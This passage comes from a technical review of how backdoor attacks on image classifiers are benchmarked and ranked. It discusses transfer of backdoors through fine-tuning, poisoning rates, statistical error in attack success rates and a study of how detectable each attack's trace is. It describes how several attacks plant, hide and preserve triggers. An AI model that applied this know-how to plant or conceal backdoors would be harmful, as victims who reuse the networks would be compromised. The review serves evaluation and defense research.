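|---|---|---|
| IMC | 98.4 | 14.3 |
| LB | 97.4 | 10.0 |
| TNN | 95.2 | 26.9 |
| RB | 94.6 | 11.0 |
| BadNets | 90.0 | 77.0 |

In the transfer from the ImageNet subset to CIFAR-10, BadNets goes from last place to first, and tau is −0.4. The order of LB, RB and IMC after the transfer means little, because all three are close to the 10% that a failed attack scores. In the opposite direction, most attacks fail (TNN, for example, scores 7.8%).

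Pang and colleagues attribute the difference between the two directions to the features each network learns. A network trained on detailed photographs learns features that also work on simpler pictures, and its response to the trigger transfers with them. The features a network learns from CIFAR-10 are less useful on ImageNet. Another possible reason is that a 3 by 3 patch covers a much larger share of a CIFAR-10 picture than of an ImageNet one, unless the pictures are rescaled.

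They attribute BadNets' success to overfitting by the stronger attacks. To reach the highest ASR, these attacks fit the trigger and the network closely to the training data, and this fit is lost on other data. They conclude that weaker attacks transfer better.

That conclusion depends almost entirely on BadNets. RB was slightly weaker than TNN on the ImageNet subset, yet it transferred worse. RB only selects its trigger from a pool, so it has less room to overfit than IMC, which adjusts individual pixels, but both fail.

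Comparing the three versions of BadNets from the transparency experiment would directly test whether overfitting is the cause, because they differ only in how the attacker optimizes the trigger. If it is, each step of optimization should make transfer worse, even when all three versions start with the same ASR.

Another possible explanation for LB's failure is that its trigger imitates the features of a class in the old dataset that the new dataset may not contain. The new classifier might then mislabel every triggered picture, but not as the class that counts as a success. An ASR of 10% therefore doesn't show whether the backdoor has disappeared or now leads to a different class. Robust accuracy would, since it would be low only in the second case. BadNets' 77% suggests that a change of classes is not always an obstacle.

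### Backdoors that fine-tuning switches on

More recent attacks are designed for full tuning on a new task. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks that hide the backdoor in a pretrained network until the victim's clean fine-tuning activates it. The paper compares its attack with several older ones, including Latent Backdoor (LB in TrojanZoo). FAB simulates the victim's fine-tuning while optimizing the network's weights, and Hibernated makes the updates from clean training also push the network towards the backdoor.

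The table shows results, in percent, for a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. The victim fine-tunes the whole network to find tumors in tissue slides or to classify aerial photographs. The flip rate counts only pictures from other classes that the network assigns to the target class with the trigger but not without it.

| Attack | Tissue slides, ASR | Tissue slides, flip rate | Aerial photographs, ASR | Aerial photographs, flip rate |
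|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison-then-Hide | 91.9 | 71.8 | 94.1 | 87.5 |
| Hibernated | 88.3 | 63.3 | 19.0 | 12.3 |
| FAB | 87.8 | 58.3 | 25.3 | 17.9 |
| Latent Backdoor (LB) | 57.0 | 1.9 | 5.4 | 0.1 |

LB's 57.0% ASR on the tissue slides is an artifact. The slides have only two classes, "tumor" and "no tumor", and the target class is "no tumor". The ASR includes slides that really show no tumor, so correct predictions on them count as successful attacks. The flip rate shows that the trigger changes almost no predictions.

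Poison-then-Hide is far ahead on the aerial photographs. On the tissue slides, the 95% intervals for the top three flip rates extend 12 to 18 points on either side, so their order is uncertain. Poison-then-Hide's inventors ran the comparison, and they assume the attacker can collect pictures for the same kind of task as the victim's.

LB collapsed in Jin and colleagues' tests but reached 95.3% in TrojanZoo, probably because fine-tuning changed the network's features much less in TrojanZoo. There, the network already classified CIFAR-10 well, and the victim trained it on CIFAR-10 again. In Jin and colleagues' tests, the victims trained an ImageNet network on a new task. Jin and colleagues also cite LB's original paper, where its ASR fell from 99% to 0% when the victim fine-tuned every layer.

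The same reasoning may explain why Poison-then-Hide works. The attacker trains the network on a task like the victim's along with the backdoor, a step Jin and colleagues find critical. A network that has already learned the task needs to change less during fine-tuning, so more of the backdoor should survive.

Testing an attack before fine-tuning can be badly misleading about how well it works afterward. On CLIP, a network pretrained on pictures and captions, FAB's attack success rate fell by 97.9 points when the victim fine-tuned the network on aerial photographs, so the rate must have been at least 97.9% before and at most 2.1% after.

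### When the pretrained network is clean

The attacker may instead have no access to the pretrained network and poison only the pictures the victim collects for the new task. Schwarzschild and colleagues included this case in their common benchmark. The CIFAR-10 version reuses the setup from their poison-rate test, with a frozen extractor pretrained on CIFAR-100 and 2,500 training pictures, but with only 25 of them poisoned. In the Tiny ImageNet version, the victim pretrains on half of the classes and trains the last layer on the other half, with 250 poisoned pictures.

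These are the success rates in percent. "Known" means the attacker has the victim's feature extractor, and "unknown" means the attacker must prepare the poison on a different one. Only the first two attacks are backdoors.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, known | CIFAR-10, unknown | CIFAR-10, from scratch | Tiny ImageNet, known | Tiny ImageNet, unknown | Tiny ImageNet, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
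| Clean-label backdoor | 5.0 | 6.5 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Hidden trigger backdoor | 10.0 | 9.5 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Feature collision | 22.0 | 7.0 | 1.3 | 49.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Convex polytope | 33.0 | 7.0 | 0.7 | 14.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85.0 | 8.5 | 2.3 | 100.0 | 10.5 | 44.0 |
| Witches' Brew | not tested | not tested | 26.0 | not tested | not tested | 32.0 |

Bullseye Polytope, a later relative of convex polytope, leads by a wide margin in transfer learning when the attacker knows the feature extractor. Witches' Brew has no transfer results, so it might have led there too. It does lead when the victim trains on CIFAR-10 from scratch. When the victim trains on Tiny ImageNet from scratch, the two attacks differ by only three successes in 25 trials.

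The hidden trigger backdoor leads on CIFAR-10 with an unknown extractor if its result is 9.5%, but Bullseye Polytope leads if it is 4.0%, the figure in the paper's appendix. The appendix also reverses the order of the two backdoors for a known extractor, with 3% for the clean-label backdoor and 2% for the hidden trigger backdoor. Both backdoors are too weak in this benchmark to be ranked reliably from either set of figures.

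The experiments that start from each attack's original setup are more useful for backdoors. On a ResNet-18, the clean-label backdoor succeeded in 80% of trials and the hidden trigger backdoor in 18%. When the victim reused a ResNet-18 feature extractor pretrained on CIFAR-100, the ranking reversed, with rates of 2% and 25%. In both settings, the gap between the two attacks is far too large to be due to chance.

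Compared with the ResNet-18 results, realistic transfer learning weakens only the clean-label backdoor. The hidden trigger backdoor gains 7 points and feature collision gains 12. Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that realistic transfer learning weakens every attack except convex polytope, but they compare with the original setups, some of which used other networks.

The reversal fits the way the two backdoors work. The clean-label backdoor relies on the network learning to detect a faint patch, which a frozen extractor can't do. The hidden trigger backdoor uses features that already exist. For each poisoned picture x, the attacker solves

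minimize ‖f(x) − f(patched picture)‖², with no pixel of x more than ε from the original

The victim's last layer then only has to map a patched image's features to the target class. This depends on f being the victim's extractor. When Schwarzschild and colleagues prepared the poison on an AlexNet and the victim used a ResNet-18, the success rate was 2%.

For dirty-label attacks, the best evidence comes from Abad and colleagues, who fine-tuned models from clean ImageNet weights with most layers frozen. At a 2% poison rate, the highest ASR was 99% for BadNets, 90% for SSBA and 59% for WaNet. At 0.5%, SSBA reached at most 50% and WaNet 12%. In BackdoorBench, which trained a PreAct-ResNet18 from scratch, SSBA nearly matched BadNets at 1% and beat it at 5%. Pretrained weights may therefore favor BadNets, but its 99% is also the best result from up to 45 combinations of patch size, position and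 color, while SSBA and WaNet had no such settings to vary.

Abad and colleagues say that backdoors are easier to plant when the victim trains from scratch, but they did not train the networks from scratch for comparison. They base the claim on AlexNet, where the ASR was almost 0% when the victim trained only the last layer and rose when the victim trained more layers. In the other three networks, the victim also retrained the batch normalization layers, which rescale signals throughout the network. AlexNet has no such layers, so it had fewer trainable weights with which to learn the trigger, which could partly explain why it seemed so robust.

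For an attacker who controls training, the starting weights matter much less. Pang and colleagues trained backdoored networks from scratch and from a clean pretrained network. Starting from scratch raised TNN from 91.5% to 98.9%, BadNets from 72.4% to 76.9% and RB from 79.2% to 81.2%, while LB and IMC stayed at 100%. The five attacks ranked in the same order either way.

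## When does a difference in a benchmark table show that one attack is stronger?

A difference in attack success rate shows that one attack is stronger in the tested setting if the difference is too large to be due to chance and both attacks were tested under the same conditions. Many differences in published tables fail at least one of these requirements. A ranking across several settings also depends on how the results are combined, and two reasonable methods can rank different attacks first.

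### How much of a gap is chance?

Two runs of the same attack usually give different ASRs, because the network's starting weights, the order of the training images and often the choice of poisoned images are random. The number of runs varies widely between studies. Schwarzschild and colleagues run 100 trials, Pang and colleagues train ten models and test 100 images on each, Abad and colleagues do five runs, and BackdoorBench's main 2022 results come from a single run.

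The results of Schwarzschild and colleagues are the easiest to check because they come with standard errors. A standard error is the typical distance between a measured result and the true value that chance alone would cause. For a success rate p in n independent trials, it is

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

In its original setup, feature collision succeeded in 92% of 100 trials, a rate with a standard error of √(0.92 × 0.08 ÷ 100), or 2.71 percentage points. Convex polytope succeeded in 88%, with a standard error of 3.25 points. The standard error of the difference is √(2.71² + 3.25²), or 4.2 points. The gap between the attacks is 4 points, less than one standard error, so it could easily be chance. A common rule of thumb is to require a gap of two standard errors, which would take about 450 trials per attack at these success rates.

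The clean-label backdoor scores 86%, with a standard error of 3.47 points, and the hidden trigger backdoor scores 69%, with a standard error of 4.62 points. The 17-point gap is about 2.9 times the standard error of the difference, and two equally strong attacks would differ by at least that much in only about one comparison in 300. But each attack ran in its own original setting, so the gap doesn't show which is stronger.

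Large tables need a stricter threshold. Eight attacks make 28 pairs, and even if all eight were equally strong, about one pair would differ by more than two standard errors.

Each ASR in TrojanZoo comes from 1,000 tests, with 100 pictures tested on each of ten models. The tests on one model are not independent, because they all depend on how that model's training turned out. Suppose the backdoor works on every picture in seven of the models and on none in the other three. The ASR is 70%, and the formula for 1,000 independent trials gives a standard error of 1.4 points. But only the ten models are independent, so the true standard error is about 15 points.

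Most cases lie between these extremes:

effective number of tests = models × pictures per model ÷ (1 + (pictures per model − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between results on the same model. It is 0 if the choice of model makes no difference, and 1 if each model either succeeds on every picture or fails on every picture. If ρ is only 0.1, TrojanZoo's 1,000 tests give about as much information as 92 independent ones.

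Pang and colleagues report only averages when they compare datasets, so ρ can't be calculated. Even if ρ were 0, IMC's one-point lead over LB on CIFAR-100 would be only 1.7 standard errors, and ABE's 1.9-point lead over BadNets on CIFAR-10 with the faint trigger would be only about one standard error.

That weakens the case that ABE and BadNets really change places between datasets. BadNets' lead on the ImageNet subset would be almost five standard errors, but ABE may not truly be ahead on the CIFAR datasets. (It does lead by a small margin in all three of the CIFAR comparisons, which counts for something.)

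A single training run can be very misleading for some attacks. Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026), in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with five seeds for each of four attacks, at a 5% poison rate. ASR varied by less than half a percentage point for BadNets, Blended and BppAttack, but WaNet's ranged from 63.6% to 99.8%. With 9,000 test images, the standard error from sampling the images would be only about half a point, so nearly all of that range comes from differences between training runs.

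The main results in the same study use one run per setting. WaNet scores 98.5%, 1.3 points behind Blended, but another seed could have put it 36 points behind. Changing the target class had a much smaller effect, shifting ASR by less than one point for all four attacks.

Five runs per attack can be enough to show that one is stronger if their results don't overlap. There are 252 ways to divide ten results into two groups of five, and only two of them put the five highest results in the same group. If the attacks are equally strong, the chance of no overlap is therefore 2 ÷ 252, or 0.8%. A rival that scored 90% in every run would fall within WaNet's range, and five runs might not be enough to tell which is stronger.

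### Are the terms equal?

Benchmarks often compare attacks that assume different levels of control over training. Of the 20 attacks in the 2024 edition of BackdoorBench, Wu and colleagues class 12 as data-poisoning, seven as training-controlled and one as both. Blended only poisons the data, while WaNet also controls training, so a higher score for WaNet may come from that control rather than from its warped trigger. A higher score for Blended is good evidence in its favor, because it assumes a weaker attacker. Neither inference holds if the evaluator removes the control over training, as Wang and colleagues did with BppAttack.

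Matching the visibility of triggers is harder than it sounds. On CIFAR-100 with 5% poison, Tajalli and colleagues report an ASR of 100% for BadNets and 99.9% for BppAttack. Two ways of measuring how much the triggers change a picture, with pixel values from 0 to 1, disagree about which is fainter:

| Measure | BadNets | BppAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of all changes | 13.3 | 24.3 |
| Largest single change | 0.839 | 0.0196 |

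BadNets changes a few pixels a lot, while BppAttack changes many pixels slightly. Matching them on one measure would make them differ more on the other, so an evaluator has to choose a measure and name it. The trigger may also differ between training and testing. On CIFAR-10, Narcissus changes pixel values by up to 0.063 in training images and up to 0.188 in test images.

Papers that introduce attacks have similar problems. Schwarzschild and colleagues point out that when convex polytope was introduced, it had a hard limit on how much it could change each pixel, but the version of feature collision it was compared with only had a penalty for large changes.

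Default settings can also put an attack at a disadvantage. Adap-Patch has an ASR of 92.2% on CIFAR-10 at a poison rate of 0.3%, but only 30.1% at 5%. On CIFAR-100, the same increase in poison rate raises its ASR from 3.0% to 66.7%. The drop on CIFAR-10 is unusual for an undefended network, and Tajalli and colleagues don't explain it. Adap-Patch is designed to weaken the connection between the trigger and the target class, so a setting that works at one poison rate may weaken it too much at another. Tuning might help, but a fair comparison would then have to give the other attacks as many tuning attempts.

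The study's low-poison results for CIFAR-10 also compare attacks at different poison rates. The rate is 2% for WaNet and BppAttack, because networks struggle to learn their faint triggers from fewer poisoned images, and 0.3% for the other data-poisoning and training-controlled attacks. WaNet's 95.3% doesn't show that it matches Blended's 94.8%, because WaNet had almost seven times as many poisoned images.

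The choice of attacks also affects a ranking. BackdoorBench (Wu et al.) leaves out methods that have too many settings or that give very different results with the same settings. This makes the benchmark easier to reproduce, but its rankings exclude attacks that might do well after careful tuning.

### Five ways to combine results

Even if the results are reliable and the terms are fair, an overall ranking requires combining the settings, and the method used to combine them matters. The 2022 BackdoorBench results for CIFAR-10 on five networks, at a 5% poison rate and without a defense, show why. Rank 1 is the highest ASR on a network.

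| Attack | Mean ASR | Lowest ASR | Mean rank | Worst rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIG | 96.9 | 95.2 | 2.2 | 4 |
| Blended | 93.3 | 74.8 | 1.4 | 3 |
| LF | 86.6 | 72.1 | 3.6 | 4 |
| Input-aware | 79.8 | 71.7 | 5.0 | 6 |
| BadNets | 71.8 | 5.9 | 5.2 | 7 |
| SSBA | 63.2 | 9.9 | 5.6 | 7 |
| LC | 51.3 | 4.2 | 5.6 | 8 |
| WaNet | 27.1 | 2.9 | 7.4 | 8 |

SIG has the highest mean ASR, but Blended has the best mean rank, 1.4, because it comes first on four networks and third on EfficientNet-B3. SIG comes fourth, second, second, second and first, for a mean rank of 2.2.

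Mean ASR and mean rank order SIG and Blended differently because of EfficientNet-B3, where SIG leads by 24.3 points. Blended leads by 1.1 to 2.5 points on each of the other four networks, which gives it the better mean rank because rank ignores the size of a lead. SIG's one large lead gives it the higher mean ASR. EfficientNet-B3 reached only 64.7% clean accuracy, and without it Blended would also have the higher mean ASR, at 97.9% against 96.3%. Blended's small leads might disappear with more runs, though.

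The third method, worst-case rank, compares attacks by the lowest position each one ever takes in the table. It also puts Blended first, but the result depends on which other attacks are included. If the table contained only Blended and SIG, each would come second at least once, so they would tie. SIG's lowest ASR, however, is 20 points above Blended's regardless of which other attacks are included.

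A fourth option is to name every attack that no other attack dominates. LF scores lower than Blended on all five networks, and Input-aware scores lower than SIG on all five, so both are excluded, as are the other four weaker attacks for the same reason. Only Blended and SIG remain, and this method doesn't rank one above the other. That is less satisfying than a single winner, but it doesn't require deciding how much each network should count.

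Kendall's tau shows whether a combined ranking fairly describes the separate ones, but it can't be used to identify the strongest attack either. The five networks form ten pairs, whose taus range from 0.14 to 0.79 and average 0.46. On average, between seven and eight of the 28 pairs of attacks reverse order from one network to another, so an overall ranking of these eight attacks would be a poor guide to any particular network.

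An attacker who thinks the victim is equally likely to use any of the five networks would naturally compare attacks by mean ASR. A defender worried about the worst case would look at the highest ASR that any attack reaches on the network they use.

### When results are missing

A missing result can change which attack ranks first. Blended does worst on EfficientNet-B3. Without that result, its mean ASR would be 97.9% over four networks, which would put it in first place ahead of SIG, with 96.9% over five. Comparing the two attacks on the four networks they share would be fairer to SIG, but it would still leave out the network where SIG has its largest lead over Blended.

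The 2024 edition of BackdoorBench lacks results for at least 3,868 of the 15,360 pairs of attacks and defenses in a full grid, even without counting undefended models. However, Wu and colleagues write that they measured every pair in each setting.

Two likely causes account for about half of the missing pairs. Three defenses need batch normalization, so they can't run on the standard versions of ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt, which would remove 12 × 3 × 5 × 4 × 2 = 1,440 pairs. If the 12 attacks include LC and SIG, the clean-label limit would remove another 640. Sixty pairs are in both groups, which leaves 1,848 missing pairs without an obvious reason. The article doesn't list them, but the suite's online leaderboard is meant to include every pair that Wu and colleagues evaluated.

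The missing results are unlikely to be random. The clean-label limit excludes LC and SIG from high poison rates, where attacks tend to have a higher ASR without a defense but some defenses work better. An average over the remaining settings could therefore be too low or too high, depending on the defense.

### Ten attacks and their footprints

In a study from October 2026, Tajalli and colleagues measure how often each backdoor works and how much of a trace it leaves. They run ten attacks with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet whose images they shrink to 80 by 80 pixels. On CIFAR-10 they also test most of the attacks with a VGG16 and ViT-Small, a vision transformer. They train the networks from scratch for 200 epochs, mostly at poison rates of 5% and 0.3%.

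DFST's trigger is a filter that changes the style of the whole image. Grond is a clean-label attack in which the attacker also controls training and prevents any channel from becoming unusually sensitive to the trigger. DFBA needs no training data because the attacker edits the weights of a trained network.

Tajalli and colleagues call a measurable trace of a backdoor a footprint, and look for footprints in three places:

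- The input footprint is the change that the trigger makes to a picture.
- The feature footprint is the separation between triggered and clean pictures in the network's internal features.
- The parameter footprint is the extent to which the backdoor depends on a few very sensitive or influential channels.

Each footprint score is the average of several measures, converted to percentiles within each dataset. In the table below, 0 is the smallest footprint and 1 the largest. The scores are averaged over all of an attack's ResNet-18 settings. The ASRs, in percent, are for CIFAR-10 at 5% poison, except for DFBA, which uses no poison.

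| Attack | Attacker controls | ASR, ResNet-18 | ASR, VGG16 | ASR, ViT-Small | Input | Feature | Parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Data | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Blended | Data | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.0 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| WaNet | Data and training | 98.5 | 99.4 | 22.1 | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| BppAttack | Data and training | 99.8 | 59.5 | 3.5 | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
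| Adap-Patch | Data | 30.1 | 28.7 | 23.4 | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| Adaptive-Blend | Data | 53.9 | 64.6 | 83.5 | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Narcissus | Data | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Grond | Data and training | 92.9 | 85.0 | 100 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| DFST | Data and training | 100 | not tested | not tested | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| DFBA | Finished network | 100 | 100 | not tested | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

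BppAttack leads Adaptive-Blend by 46 points on ResNet-18 and trails it by 80 on ViT-Small. Even with only one run per setting, a reversal of that size is hard to attribute to chance. ViT-Small reaches only 80.6% clean accuracy without an attack, but BadNets, Blended, Narcissus and Grond all work on it, so poor training can't be the whole reason BppAttack fails there.

The dataset can also reverse the order. At a poison rate of 0.3% on the ResNet-18, Narcissus leads Adaptive-Blend by 11 points on CIFAR-10 and 17 on Tiny ImageNet, but trails it by 49 points on CIFAR-100 and 41 on Imagenette.

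BppAttack has the smallest input footprint, Adap-Patch the smallest feature footprint and Grond the smallest parameter footprint. Grond is the most balanced across the three, but its input footprint is close to the middle of the range.

A small feature footprint may only mean that the attack failed. When BppAttack's poison rate on Tiny ImageNet drops from 5% to 0.3%, one measure of its footprint falls from 1.36 to 0.05, but its ASR also falls from 98.4% to 4.7%. At the lower rate, there is little to detect because the network has not learned the backdoor.

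Tajalli and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison twice, first excluding settings with an ASR below 60%, then those below 80%. The same three attacks still had the smallest footprints, but the 80% limit left Adap-Patch and Grond with only one of their eight settings each. To check those two results, they trained each of these two attacks 14 more times, using different target classes in some runs, and compared them with 28 models trained with four other attacks. Every run had a smaller footprint than any of the 28 models on two of the three measures for that attack's type of footprint, but the ranges overlapped on the third.

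Some of the measures are unreliable for ranking. CLP uses one of them to decide which channels to remove, and its rankings of the same four attacks agree no better between seeds than random orders would (average tau of −0.07). Another parameter measure, which combines a channel's response to the trigger with its influence on later layers, gave the same order for every seed.

The study also tests whether one kind of footprint can substitute for another. Across 76 settings, the average correlation between measures of the same footprint is 0.50 higher than between measures of different footprints. Settings that share an attack aren't independent, just as pictures tested on one model aren't, so Tajalli and colleagues drew ten attacks at random, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the difference using all the settings for each attack drawn. They repeated this 2,000 times. The 95% interval runs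 from 0.28 to 0.62, so the difference is unlikely to depend on one or two attacks.

The apparent trade-off between input and parameter footprints is less certain. Attacks with fainter triggers tend to have larger parameter footprints, with an average correlation of −0.24, but the interval (−0.41 to 0.07) includes zero.

Tajalli and colleagues warn against reading their results as "a single ranking of attack strength". They ran each attack in its intended setting, so the attackers' powers and constraints differ. DFBA reaches 100% ASR with an attacker who can rewrite the network, while Narcissus reaches 100% on CIFAR-10 by altering images without changing their labels. Ranking the two as equal would reveal little about which is the greater achievement or which a particular victim should worry about.

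### What to fix, vary and report

Data-poisoning and training-controlled attacks need separate rankings because they assume different attacker capabilities. So do clean-label and dirty-label attacks if some of them can't be run at the chosen poison rate. Within each group, the evaluator should fix the victim's training recipe, the largest acceptable loss of clean accuracy and a limit on trigger visibility. The evaluator should also state how visibility is measured and apply the limit to both training and test images. Every attack should get the same number of tuning attempts, on images not used in the final test.

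The evaluator can vary the dataset, architecture, poison rate and training recipe, preferably one at a time, so that a reversal in the ranking has only one likely cause. At least one poison rate should be low enough to keep attack success rates well below 100%, because the order of attacks means little near that limit. Each repetition should train a new model with a new seed and a new random choice of poisoned images, because testing one model on more images doesn't show how much results vary between training runs.

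Tajalli and colleagues recommend reporting the attacker's powers, poison rate, clean accuracy and ASR together, along with the type of footprint behind any claim that an attack is stealthy. Readers also need the result for every setting, a reason for any missing result, the number of trained models and the spread of results between them. Researchers should choose how to combine results before seeing them, since someone who chose after seeing the 2022 table could make either SIG or Blended the winner.

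Such a comparison would take 720 models for eight attacks, three datasets, three networks and two poison rates, with five runs of each combination. Abad and colleagues trained 11,120, mostly for BadNets. Their models started from pretrained weights, so each probably needed less compute to train, but a much smaller study could still compare more attacks by spreading its training runs more evenly.
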